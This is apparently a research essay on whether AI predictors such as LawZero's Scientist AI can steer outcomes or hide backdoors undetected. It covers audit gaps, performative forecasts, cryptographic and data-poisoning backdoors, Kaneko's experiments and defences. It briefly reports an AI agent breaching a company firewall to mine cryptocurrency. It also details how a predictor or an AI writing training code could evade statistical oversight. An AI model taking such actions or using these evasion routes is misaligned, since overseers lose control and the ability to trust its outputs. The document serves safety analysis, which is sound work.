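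The distinction complicates the safety argument behind Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues set aside honest, uncoordinated mistakes and argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. A gap in the training data could cause honest mistakes that are coordinated, because it would affect many related queries in the same direction. A test of S could detect those underestimates if the outcomes were available, but it couldn't distinguish them from underestimates caused by a hidden goal.

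A city that only wants accurate estimates of bridge repairs may not care much about the cause, since it can correct the estimates either way. The cause matters more for predicting how the model will answer new kinds of question. A gap in the data on steel bridges should affect only estimates for steel bridges, but a bias towards the contractor might also distort estimates for roads, tunnels or lawsuits.

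Past behaviour may not show which of these to expect. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how each affects its current patients. It must then treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. They construct two internal models that fit everything an observer has seen but lead to opposite choices for the new patients. On a scale where outcomes score between 0 and 1, the AI might believe that the second treatment is worse than the first by as much as 0.4 or better by as much as 0.8. The observer already knows what the AI is trying to maximise, whereas an auditor who finds a non-zero S doesn't know whether the predictor is trying to achieve anything.

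## When steering can escape statistical tests

An auditor can measure steering from a record of questions, estimates and outcomes, but only under certain conditions. The outcomes must become known, and the record must include many accurate ones for the questions people really ask. People must also respond roughly in proportion to the estimates, and the estimates must not change the answers. If any of these conditions fails, a predictor may be able to steer unnoticed, usually without needing a secret key.

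### Outcomes that never arrive

Some questions are never answered. Mathematicians may never settle a given conjecture, and nobody can observe what would have happened if a city had made a different decision.

A predictor's estimates can also determine which outcomes are observed. Suppose a city rejects any bridge design with an estimated repair risk above 0.30. If the predictor underestimates the risk of a favoured contractor's designs, the city builds those bridges, and their repair records eventually expose the error. But if the predictor gives a rival's design 0.35 when the true risk is 0.25, the city rejects it. There is then no repair record from which to compute a residual, and the favoured contractor has one fewer competitor. The city could recover some of the missing outcomes by building a random one in twenty of the designs it would otherwise reject. Detecting an average error of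 0.05 takes about 860 outcomes, so the city would need about 17,200 of these designs to sample from.

Outcomes can also arrive and be wrong. If Y′ is the recorded outcome and Y the true one, the auditor's average becomes

E[(Y′ − q)·g] = −S + E[(Y′ − Y)·g]

Suppose 30 per cent of the contractor's bridges need repairs, but the predictor estimated 25 per cent and the contractor reports only five of every six repairs. The records then also show 25 per cent, so comparing them with the prediction doesn't reveal the steering. This can happen without dishonesty if human graders can't properly evaluate an answer and miss the same problems that the predictor understates.

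For questions with no observed answer, Bengio and colleagues rely partly on consistency. Scientist AI is meant to support its estimates with explicit statements, each with its own probability, and training penalises probabilities that don't fit together. This should expose a distortion that contradicts the predictor's other answers, but not one built into its starting assumptions. If the right probability for a hypothesis is 0.30 and a forecaster doubles its prior odds, correct reasoning from the same evidence gives 0.46, and every related answer will agree with it. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a predictor might have information that its stated explanations leave out, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge, which their design only partly solves.

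### One answer, or very few

Suppose a government asks a predictor once whether a dam will fail, and it returns a probability of 0.10 when the right figure is 0.20. For a single yes-or-no outcome, the largest advantage any test can have equals the error, which is 0.1 here. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, and neither does asking the predictor again, because there is still only one outcome.

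A very large error is easier to catch. If the predictor had returned 0.001, and that forecast were honest, the dam would fail only once in a thousand such cases, so a failure would be evidence of bias. But the auditor gets this evidence only after the dam has failed. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause and that would require many errors or very large ones. This limit is reasonable for a plan that has to pass many checks, but it excludes the government's question about the dam.

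A predictor may answer many questions of which only a few matter. Suppose it answers 100,000 questions a year and shifts only its answers about the ten largest contracts, by 0.1 each. An auditor would need about 21 billion labelled cases to detect this by averaging over all the answers, but only about 214 by looking at just the largest contracts. At ten a year, those 214 cases would take 21 years to collect. Pooling records from a hundred cities would shorten this to a few months, provided that the shift favoured the same kind of outcome in all of them.

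### Decisions that turn on a threshold

A fixed cut-off breaks the link between steering, S, and outcomes, because a tiny shift in an estimate can reverse a decision completely.

Suppose the predictor is biased towards getting more bridges built, and the city approves every design with an estimated risk below 0.30. One per cent of designs have a true risk between 0.30 and 0.31. If the predictor lowers only those estimates, by 0.01 each, the city approves all of them. S is 0.0001, but 1 per cent of the city's decisions have changed. To detect this, an auditor who averaged over every design would need about 214 million labelled cases. An auditor who could pick out the affected designs would need about 21,400 labelled cases in that band, or 2.1 million overall, because only 1 per cent of designs fall in it.

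In practice the auditor sees only the reported estimates, and the lowered ones are mixed with those of designs whose true risk is between 0.29 and 0.30. If the two groups are equally common, the average error in that range is 0.005. The auditor then needs about 86,000 cases there, or 4.3 million overall.

However, this crude version of the distortion leaves a gap that anyone can see before any outcomes arrive, because no estimate ever falls between 0.30 and 0.31. If one in a hundred honest estimates should fall in that range, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that 300 honest estimates would include none. The predictor can close the gap by also raising the estimates of an equal number of rival designs from just below the line to just above it, and the auditor then has to wait for outcomes again.

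Scientist AI's guardrail also uses a threshold, which it applies to the difference between the log-odds of harm if the system acts and the log-odds if it does nothing. (The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)).) Suppose the threshold corresponds to a 0.001 risk of harm, and the predictor gives 0.0009 to plans whose true risk is 0.0012. Detecting this error would require running roughly 100,000 such plans and tracking their outcomes. About 120 of them would cause harm, which few people would accept for the sake of an audit.

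### Questions that come up only in use

Everything so far assumes that the auditor's cases resemble the questions people ask. Tests before release often don't meet this assumption because they tend to use questions with known answers. Those questions concern the past, while most users ask about the future. A predictor that distorted only its answers about events after its release date would pass every such test.

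In the medical example from Bellot and colleagues, a drug fixes the new patients' blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of the earlier patients happened to have. The observer knows how each treatment worked for those patients, but the other 60 per cent could have responded in any way if the drug had fixed their blood pressure. The AI's expected result for each treatment can therefore lie anywhere in a range 0.6 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their theorem implies that, if a condition such as this blood pressure is equally common under both treatments, an observer can't rule out either choice unless the condition held in more than half of the past cases. If it never held, as with a date after release, the range covers the whole scale.

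These results concern an agent with a known objective, so they apply to a predictor only by analogy. The practical problem is also less severe once people start using the predictor, because the auditor can then draw cases from that use. A test on 21,400 of those outcomes will reveal a distortion confined to real use if S is 0.01, as it would any other distortion of that size. But the predictor will have been steering while the outcomes came in, and outcomes for five-year repair forecasts take years to arrive.

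Bengio and colleagues also specify that their predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it would have to recognise a test from the question alone. Testers can put a fake date in a question, but they can't fake a clue that nobody can compute yet, such as the factors of RSA-2048.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Forecasts about people can change what those people do. A prediction is performative if publishing it affects the outcome it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this effect made economic forecasting impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys how machine learning has taken up the problem since Juan Perdomo and co-authors gave it a general framework in 2020.

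Suppose a predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month, and R(q) is the true chance of failure once it has published q. If q is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and R(q) is 0.05. If q is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and R(q) is 0.99. The predictor can publish either 0.05 or 0.99, and whichever it publishes will be correct.

Across 1,000 such banks, the lower forecast leads to about 50 failures and the higher one to about 990. In both cases q equals R(q), so the residuals average zero for every g an auditor might try. The formula therefore gives an S of zero, even though the choice of forecast determines whether about 940 banks fail.

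In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that at least one self-consistent forecast exists whenever R is continuous. This is because a continuous curve from one side of a square to the other has to cross the diagonal somewhere, and it may cross more than once. If R rose smoothly in the bank example, there would be a third self-consistent forecast between the other two, perhaps at 0.5, where half the depositors leave and the bank is equally likely to survive or fail.

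Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a developer can efficiently find a predictor that passes a large collection of residual tests, no matter how its forecasts influence outcomes. The method adjusts the predictor each round as outcomes come in, then answers each new question with a randomly chosen earlier version. With n rounds, the remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Perdomo also proved that a predictor can pass every bounded test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if a forecast of 0.5 causes each bank to have a 50% chance of survival, the outcomes look exactly as they would if the predictor had not affected them.

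Rewarding accuracy can make the problem worse. The expected squared error of a correct forecast q is q(1 − q), which is 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the bank run. A predictor trained to minimise the error of its published forecasts would therefore learn to forecast the run. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the world as it is, from steering, which moves the world towards conditions that are easier to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, wants to remove this incentive by never letting the consequences of a forecast influence training. That addresses why a predictor might steer towards the run, but an auditor with only the residuals still couldn't detect the steering.

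Most forecasts are only partly self-fulfilling. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models this by letting the true probability move from p to αq + (1 − α)p after the predictor publishes q. If q is too high by b, the event becomes more likely by αb, and the average residual shrinks from −b to −(1 − α)b. With α at 0.9 and an error of 0.05, the event's probability rises by 0.045, but the residual is only 0.005 in size. An auditor then needs about 86,000 cases to detect the error, instead of 860. The number of cases needed grows without limit as α approaches 1.

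Retraining doesn't necessarily correct the problem. After a predictor has announced a run at every bank, the new data show that nearly every bank failed, and a model trained on those data will announce runs again. Such a model is called performatively stable, because the data it produces give no reason to change it. Perdomo and co-authors proved in 2020 that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

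ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change, γ measures how sharply the training loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data. There is therefore only one stable model when the model influences the data weakly and the loss is well behaved. The bank example has two stable models, so it must violate the condition. Even a single stable model can be poor, since *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable models can be arbitrarily worse than the best available model.

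*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines several ways to get accurate forecasts without creating a preference among self-fulfilling ones. Prediction markets in which each trader has little influence come close to this, but something still has to determine which forecast is published. Bengio and colleagues assign that choice to the scaffold, ordinary code around the predictor that follows stated criteria and that developers can inspect. For the bank, the scaffold could query the predictor about what would happen after each possible forecast, then publish the one that leads to fewer failures. However, it would rely on the predictor's answers, and only the published forecast could be tested against outcomes. If the predictor gave the false answer that publishing 0.05 would still cause a run, the scaffold would publish 0.99, and the outcomes would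 match that forecast.

Another approach is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this restores a single right answer if the forecast can affect the outcome only through that response. In the bank example, the predictor would give a probability of 0.05 if depositors stay and 0.99 if they withdraw, and publishing these numbers would not change either probability.

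But the auditor can't see the outcomes of an option nobody chose, as with the rival's rejected bridges. Suppose a bank has a 0.10 chance of failing if the government guarantees its deposits and a 0.40 chance if it doesn't. The predictor correctly forecasts 0.40 without a guarantee but falsely forecasts 0.50 with one. The government therefore offers no guarantee, and four in ten such banks fail, as forecast. Boeken and colleagues call such a forecast observationally correct but counterfactually wrong, and they prove that the usual scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts here.

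### A partner who holds the key

None of these ways of escaping detection needs cryptography. But a secret helps when someone outside the predictor can profit from its errors. The closest worked-out case comes from finance. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a bank that holds loans in N classes, such as mortgages to similar borrowers in one state. Some classes are "lemons", whose loans always default, and only the bank knows which ones. All other loans default half the time. The bank bundles the loans into M products with D loans each, and every product pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default.

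If the bank assigns loans at random, the lemons spread thinly and do little damage. But the bank can concentrate lemons in some of the products. Suppose a product has 10,000 loans and pays nothing if more than 5,150 default. Without lemons, about 5,000 default, with a standard deviation of 50, so the product pays nothing about 0.1 per cent of the time. Replacing 600 of the loans with lemons raises the average number of defaults to 5,300, and the product then pays nothing about 99.9 per cent of the time.

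Buyers can see which loans went into which product. To find the planted imbalance, they have to detect that some group of loan classes appears unusually often in some group of products, without knowing either group in advance. Computer scientists call this the planted dense subgraph problem. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible group, but Arora and colleagues assume that, within stated limits on the size and density of the planted cluster, no efficient algorithm can tell an assignment of loans to products that contains one from a random assignment with any fixed advantage. They chose almost the strongest version of this assumption consistent with the best algorithms then known, so it is bolder than assuming that one-way functions exist.

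Buyers can lose much more from a planted cluster than from random bundling. If there are n lemon classes, random bundling reduces the buyers' loss from n to n·N/(M√D), while the planted cluster raises it to n·√(N/M), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With N = 100,000 classes and M = 10,000 products of D = 10,000 loans each, the loss is a tenth of n under random bundling and about three times n with the planted cluster.

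Unlike a dormant backdoor, this hidden pattern moves money in every sale, so once the loans mature, buyers find that their products have paid much less than they expected. In the basic model they can also find the cause easily, because every loan in a lemon class has defaulted, which would almost never happen in a good class.

Arora and colleagues then alter the model to make the lemons harder to recognise. Good classes now have default rates anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, and bad ones from 50 to 80 per cent, so half the good classes look just like bad ones. They prove, for a slightly different kind of random assignment and under a separate hardness assumption, that buyers can't locate the planted cluster even after the defaults. They don't claim that the planting itself is undetectable, and buyers could detect it in that version by counting the loans in each product. The shorter version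 of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, published in Communications of the ACM, goes further and states that, for suitable settings, buyers can't detect the tampering even after the defaults. The theorem in the full paper supports only the narrower claim that buyers can't locate the cluster.

A predictor with a partner could work in a similar way. Suppose insurers price cover against bridge repairs using estimates that are 0.05 too high or too low in a pseudorandom pattern. The errors favour nobody on average, but a partner with the key can buy only the underpriced policies and gain an average of five pence per pound of cover. If the partner buys under one name, about 860 settled policies are enough to detect that this customer does suspiciously well. If the partner buys a tenth of all policies under hundreds of names, and other customers' choices are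 unrelated to the errors, the insurers lose an average of half a penny per pound of cover. About 86,000 policies would then be enough to detect the loss, but not to identify who caused it or which estimates were wrong.

### Which gaps depend on cryptography

A simple way to sort these gaps is to ask whether an auditor with unlimited computing power, but no additional data, could close them.

| Gap | Would unlimited computing power close it? | What the auditor lacks |
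|---|---|---|
| Missing or false outcomes | No | True outcomes |
| One decision, or very few | No | Repeated cases |
| Small shifts near a threshold | No | Up to millions of labelled cases |
| Self-fulfilling forecasts | No | Outcomes under forecasts that nobody published |
| Distortion only in real use | Only if it waits for a clue that is hard to compute | Cases from real use, or the clue |
| Planted cluster in financial products | Yes | A feasible way to search for it |
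| Partner with a key, trading under many names | Yes, given enough settled cases | The key |

The last two gaps require someone who knows the secret and acts on it, and that person's profit eventually shows up as other people's losses. Ordinary training could lead a predictor into any of the first four, which require no key, partner or plan, and the missing evidence might never become available.

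## How a hidden bias could enter a model

The backdoor proofs all assume that someone builds the backdoor, so it isn't obvious that ordinary training, which has no such builder, could produce anything similar. Kaneko answers part of this question by examining how information about a secret can reach a model.

Every backdoor needs a trigger condition, a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. It might require a valid signature, or just a particular word. Kaneko lists six routes by which information about the condition can reach a model:

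- the labels in the training data, if somebody marks which examples should activate the backdoor
- the training inputs, if somebody designs them around the secret
- the random numbers used in training
- the weights, if somebody edits them directly
- the input at the time of use, if it includes a key
- an outside service that the model consults, such as a program that checks signatures

According to Kaneko, no known cryptographic backdoor relies on labels alone, and Kaneko's theorem explains why. Snoogle's signature check goes directly into the model, and the random-feature versions use the random numbers. A 2024 construction by Andis Draguns and colleagues writes cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

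### Installing a condition through labels means learning it

Suppose Snoogle can poison the training data but can't change the weights or the random numbers. It adds applications to the data, labelling each one "approve" if it meets a secret condition. The attack works if the finished model usually approves new applications that meet the condition and rarely approves others by mistake.

An investigator who has a similar set of labelled applications, and knows the training procedure, can then take three steps:

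1. Run Snoogle's training procedure on the labelled applications.
2. Give the resulting model a new application.
3. Predict that the application meets the condition if the backdoor activates, and that it doesn't if the backdoor stays silent.

These steps amount to a method for learning the condition from examples. The investigator's error rate is

ε₁ × Pr[trigger] + ε₀ × Pr[not a trigger]

where ε₁ is the share of triggers that the backdoor misses and ε₀ is the share of other inputs on which it misfires. If the backdoor misses 10 per cent of triggers, misfires on 5 per cent of other applications, and a tenth of all applications are triggers, the investigator is wrong 5.5 per cent of the time.

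So an investigator can learn any condition that Snoogle can install through labels, with no more examples than Snoogle used. Snoogle can't install a condition this way if no efficient method can learn it from examples. For example, no efficient method can predict a pseudorandom function's values on new inputs without the key, so a predictor couldn't learn from labels to add errors in a pseudorandom pattern to questions it had never seen.

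Adding a secret key doesn't help Snoogle. If the key is in the input, an investigator who can see everything the model receives can read it. If the key is in the weights, it must have got there through the labels, and the same argument applies.

### Two secrets, one of them learnable

Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker trained the models to answer certain lists, called triggers, with a fixed phrase. To decide whether a list was a trigger, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was 512 or more.

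In the first version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the condition depended only on whether the number in one secret position was at least 512, and there were 16 possible secrets. In the second version, all 16 weights were random, which allowed 2^160 possible secrets. Learning these weights from examples is a version of a lattice problem that cryptographers consider hard when the lists are long enough.

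The defender received as many labelled lists as the attacker and trained the same base model to say whether a list was a trigger. Half the lists were triggers, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the accuracies on new lists were:

| Model | One position: attacker | One position: defender | Random weights: attacker | Random weights: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
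| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

When the secret was a single position, both attacker and defender improved with more data. With Qwen, both scored close to guessing with 10 triggers and reached 0.79 and 0.76 with 1,000. When the weights were random, neither did better than guessing with any amount of data. The attacker's models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many labels without learning a rule that worked on new lists.

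Kaneko attributes the second result, the models' failure to learn the condition, to gradient descent, and doesn't claim that lists of 16 numbers are cryptographically secure. Gradient descent also fails to learn parity (whether a secret subset of bits contains an odd number of ones), although ordinary linear algebra solves it easily from clean examples. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can't install this condition with standard training, but another method might be able to learn it.

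A second experiment used conditions that required up to ten particular strings to appear together in a text. Kaneko tried six sample sizes, from 30 to 10,000 examples, to measure how many the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5 per cent error. For every number of strings, their typical requirements were either the same sample size or two neighbouring sizes.

Kaneko then took away the defender's labels. The defender instead used Piccolo, a program that searches a model for likely triggers, and watched which inputs activated the backdoor. This worked just as well for one or two strings and took about one step more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The learning was no harder than before, so the added difficulty came from finding good examples.

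Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers are a type of sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. Averaged over the four models, the attacker's accuracies were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to be hard to detect with particular methods, but that gave no protection against a defender with labelled examples.

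### What labelled examples can't settle

The theorem only concerns reconstructing a condition from labelled examples. Kaneko distinguishes this from noticing that a backdoor exists, finding a first trigger or removing the behaviour. For example, a model can learn the crude password backdoor from labelled examples, but an investigator who has never seen a doctored application and can only submit new ones still has to guess the password.

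Examples of triggers may also be scarce. If one application in 100,000 were a trigger, the bank would have to check a billion applications to collect 10,000 triggers, and it would need some way to recognise them. Kaneko suggests that defenders could get triggers by attacking their own models or by investigating incidents, so some of the evidence may arrive only after the backdoor has done harm.

The theorem assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work, and that the random numbers don't depend on the condition. It doesn't restrict a builder who chooses those numbers or edits the weights, as in the cryptographic constructions.

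The assumption about random numbers also limits what the theorem implies for an unplanned bias. Snoogle chooses its condition before training starts, but an accidental bias has no fixed form in advance, and its final form may depend on the network's random starting weights. A developer could check for this dependence by retraining the model with new random numbers, because a bias that came from the data should return in much the same form.

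If a model learned a bias from its data, somebody who trained another model on the same data could reproduce it. They might not recognise it as a bias, though, because both models would have it and their agreement would look like confirmation.

### Training with no stake in the outcome

Kaneko's theorem concerns secrets installed on purpose, but a model can also acquire a direction that nobody intended. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes two ways this can happen. A language model first learns to imitate human writing, much of which people wrote in pursuit of goals, and it may pick up some of those goals. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results and so trains the model to behave more like an agent. LawZero cites a December 2025 preprint in which researchers at Alibaba reported that one of their AI agents had opened a connection through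 the company's firewall and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. The company's security team noticed, so the unwanted behaviour was not well hidden in that case.

Scientist AI's design is meant to close off both sources. To discourage imitation, its developers would rewrite the training data so that most texts record who said what. "The bridge is safe" would become "the contractor stated in 2024 that the bridge is safe", and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the claim was true. To avoid rewarding results, they would use consequence-invariant training, which never favours a predictor because of the effects its answers would have.

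Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the training objective, to every update of the weights, and to the choice of which version of the model to keep. Suppose a city tried two versions of its bridge predictor for a year and kept the one whose published forecasts were more accurate. That would break the rule, because a version's forecasts could become more accurate by influencing events. The city could still add its observations to the dataset for a later training run, as ordinary records. It could also ask the predictor about the consequences of its forecasts, as long as no version gained an advantage from causing them.

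A mathematical version of the rule uses symmetries. Imagine relabelling possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, for instance by swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. If σ is such a relabelling, a predictor Q is consequence-invariant when

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every question y and context x. The Bayesian posterior meets this condition because it depends only on the prior and on past data. So does a useless predictor that always returns 0.5, so the condition doesn't guarantee accuracy. For a training process, the requirement is that relabelling the predictor before and after an update leaves the probability of that update unchanged. The predictor itself may still break the symmetry through ordinary errors.

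Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line. The published forecast sets the probability of a step to the right, within limits of 0.25 and 0.75, so any forecast between those limits is self-fulfilling. To steer the marker to position 5, a predictor would have to forecast a probability above 0.5 at both −3 and 3, since both are left of 5. But the setup is symmetric around 0, so a consequence-invariant predictor that favours a step right at −3 must favour a step left by the same amount at 3. It therefore can't steer the marker to 5 from both positions. It could still steer the marker to 0, because favouring steps towards 0 from either side is symmetric.

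Many real goals probably lack a useful mirror image. A relabelling must leave the past unchanged, and two contractors have different histories, so swapping their futures would usually alter some probabilities. A bank's survival and its failure also have different probabilities and effects. Bengio and colleagues accept that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries exist, but don't analyse this further.

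Bengio and colleagues also admit that the training requirement is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior". A developer would have to establish it by examining the training process, and they think it should be possible to design an objective that meets the requirement by definition. They haven't yet worked out exactly how the mathematical version relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add in *The Scientist AI* that making the predictor accurate about what would happen after each possible forecast remains an open practical problem.

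### How rare a dangerous predictor would be

Even without a reward for steering, training might accidentally produce a dangerous predictor that steers. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that this is more likely to happen partway through training than at either end, because a randomly initialised network has no coherent goals and the posterior it is training towards has no preferences.

Bengio and colleagues argue that such an accident is very unlikely, because steering towards a difficult outcome requires many decisions to fit together. They therefore claim that intention has a recognisable statistical signature. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) gives an example from the board game Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn, and winning takes about a hundred such moves, random play has a 0.01^100, or 10^−200, chance of winning.

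The 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to let through 100 unsafe replies to each of them. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues use this calculation to illustrate scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

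They need dangerous predictors to be rare among fairly accurate ones too, since nobody would deploy a random network. They therefore score every predictor by its loss, which is zero for the Bayesian posterior and rises as the answers move away from it, and group predictors with similar losses into bands. Two quantities then limit the risk:

- R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, among randomly initialised networks.
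- C is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band.

The theorem is

Pr[training produces a dangerous predictor] ≤ C × R

If R were one in a trillion and training made dangerous predictors a thousand times more common within their bands, the risk would be at most one in a billion. The proof only adds up the risk across the bands, so the result depends on R being small and C staying moderate. Bengio and colleagues call the second assumption "no large enrichment". They defend it by arguing that a consequence-invariant process gets no direct information about which predictors are dangerous, so it could favour them only through accidental correlations with features such as accuracy.

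A fallback argument doesn't need this assumption. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the posterior, so if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the finished predictor should be too. But a dangerous predictor could emerge before then, and developers would still have to check that the posterior is safe.

### Objections to counting predictors

The size of R depends on how freely a network's errors can vary. Bengio and colleagues work out a simple case in which the errors can point in d independent directions, all equally likely, and m of those directions matter for the harm. On average, a fraction m/d of the total squared error lies in the harmful directions. If that average is 1 per cent and a dangerous predictor needs 5 per cent, their formula limits the fraction of dangerous predictors to

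exp(−0.0206 × d)

With a million independent directions, the limit is below 10^−8,900. With a hundred, it is about 0.13, which gives almost no protection.

A neural network uses the same weights to answer every question, so its errors on related questions tend to occur together. In the chatbot example, suppose that one predictor in 10,000 failed to recognise harm that builds up gradually. That failure alone could cause all 10,000 dangerous errors, so the fraction of dangerous predictors would be at least 10^−4 instead of 10^−20,000. A gap in the data on steel bridges could likewise produce thousands of errors that favour one contractor. Bengio and colleagues recognise that their limit could fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises and that many networks share. They expect harmful patterns to lie elsewhere, but they haven't shown this for any particular harm.

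Counting arguments have also been wrong about neural networks before. In Kaneko's first experiment, the training labels did not determine the answer for any new list. Nearly all the rules that fitted the labels would have done no better than guessing on new lists, yet Qwen reached 91 per cent when the secret was a single position. Gradient descent had found one of the rare rules that generalise, because it favours some rules, often simple ones, far more than others. In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected similarly to a counting argument for the opposite conclusion, that AI systems would probably learn to scheme.

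Bengio and colleagues partly address this by counting predictors according to how often random initialisation produces them, which may already account for some of the preference for simple rules. Their more detailed bound also includes a term for how far this differs from a neutral count. A preference for simplicity would make a pseudorandom pattern of errors less likely, but it might make an ordinary bias more likely, because "underestimate the risk for this contractor" is also a simple rule.

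Some researchers worry instead about an inner optimiser, a process inside the trained network that pursues its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that a harmful plan requires the same coordinated errors whether they come from an inner optimiser or from poor approximation, so those errors should be equally rare in both cases. This reply depends on the claim that coordinated errors are rare. But an inner optimiser would be a single cause of many errors, and the calculation that assumes independent errors leaves out that case.

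Suppose a developer drew random networks until one predicted well, instead of using gradient descent. C would then be exactly 1, because the developer would have selected only for low loss. The risk would depend entirely on how many accurate random networks are dangerous. Random networks almost never predict well, so nobody could run this procedure for a large model. R therefore cannot be measured directly for large models, where it matters most.

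Bengio and colleagues propose an indirect check. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses, and if they found many in a narrow band, the claim that R is small would be false. They could also test whether information available during training, such as the size of the gradients, helps identify dangerous predictors within a band. If it did, C might be large. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a failed search wouldn't prove the predictor safe.

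### When somebody is building after all

Ordinary training seems very unlikely to produce a cryptographic backdoor by accident. Nothing obvious in the training process would lead a model to assemble the many parts of a signature check, and training on labels can't teach a model a condition that is hard to learn.

Both arguments give less assurance about ordinary steering. Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule out a bias towards one contractor, and a model can easily learn such a bias from distorted data. The rarity argument is weakest when many errors have one simple cause. Training therefore seems much more likely to produce this kind of bias than a cryptographic backdoor.

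The rarity argument also assumes that nobody has engineered the prior or the data. Suppose Snoogle duplicates every record in which one contractor's bridge needed no repairs. Each record is true, but the odds against repairs double, and a predictor that treated the copies as separate observations would lower its estimated probability of repairs from 0.30 to about 0.18. If the posterior included this distortion, a predictor that reproduced it perfectly would have zero loss. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor by its expected harm under the posterior, so a distorted posterior could also make the predictor seem safe.

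When asked about poisoned data after the 2025 talk, Bengio said the system would record doubtful texts as claims by their sources. That helps against false statements, but it wouldn't expose a misleading selection of true ones. Bengio and colleagues think selecting data to steer a predictor would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but their argument doesn't cover deliberate attempts.

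The random starting weights matter in a similar way, because the value of R describes networks that began with honestly generated random numbers. If Snoogle supplied the numbers, every network could contain a secret direction, as in the random-feature constructions, and no efficient test would detect the change in the starting distribution. A rarity estimate based on honestly generated weights wouldn't apply to these networks, so a developer who relied on it would need random numbers that Snoogle couldn't choose.

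The builder might also be an AI system. If it wrote the training code, it could choose the random numbers, select the data or edit the weights, just as a dishonest engineer could, and Kaneko's theorem wouldn't prevent this. A model that can carry out known algorithms while it reasons wouldn't have to learn a cryptographic function from examples. If it had the key, perhaps from its instructions or memorised text, it could follow a published method. This ability wouldn't help it work out an unknown key from labels, so it would still have to get the key another way. Training records might show how the model got the key, although an AI system with enough access might be able to alter them.

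## Catching or cancelling a hidden bias without locating it

A bank that can't tell whether its loan model contains a backdoor can still protect itself by checking each application as it arrives, processing the model's answers so that a backdoor no longer affects them, or controlling the training. The cryptographer Or Zamir, who helped build the first undetectable backdoors, compares such defences to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there aren't any. Several theorems show that these defences can work, but the theorems rely on strong assumptions, and most of the defences handle dormant triggers better than steering.

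### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe the bank's problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest model f, which answers yes or no, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored model f*. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
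4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender can read the whole model and run it on additional random inputs, but has no separate source of honest answers. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The defender can win half the time by guessing.

Checking a particular input is easier than judging the model alone. For example, if the bank found Snoogle's signature check in the weights, it still couldn't produce a trigger, but it could run the check on every application and reject any that passed.

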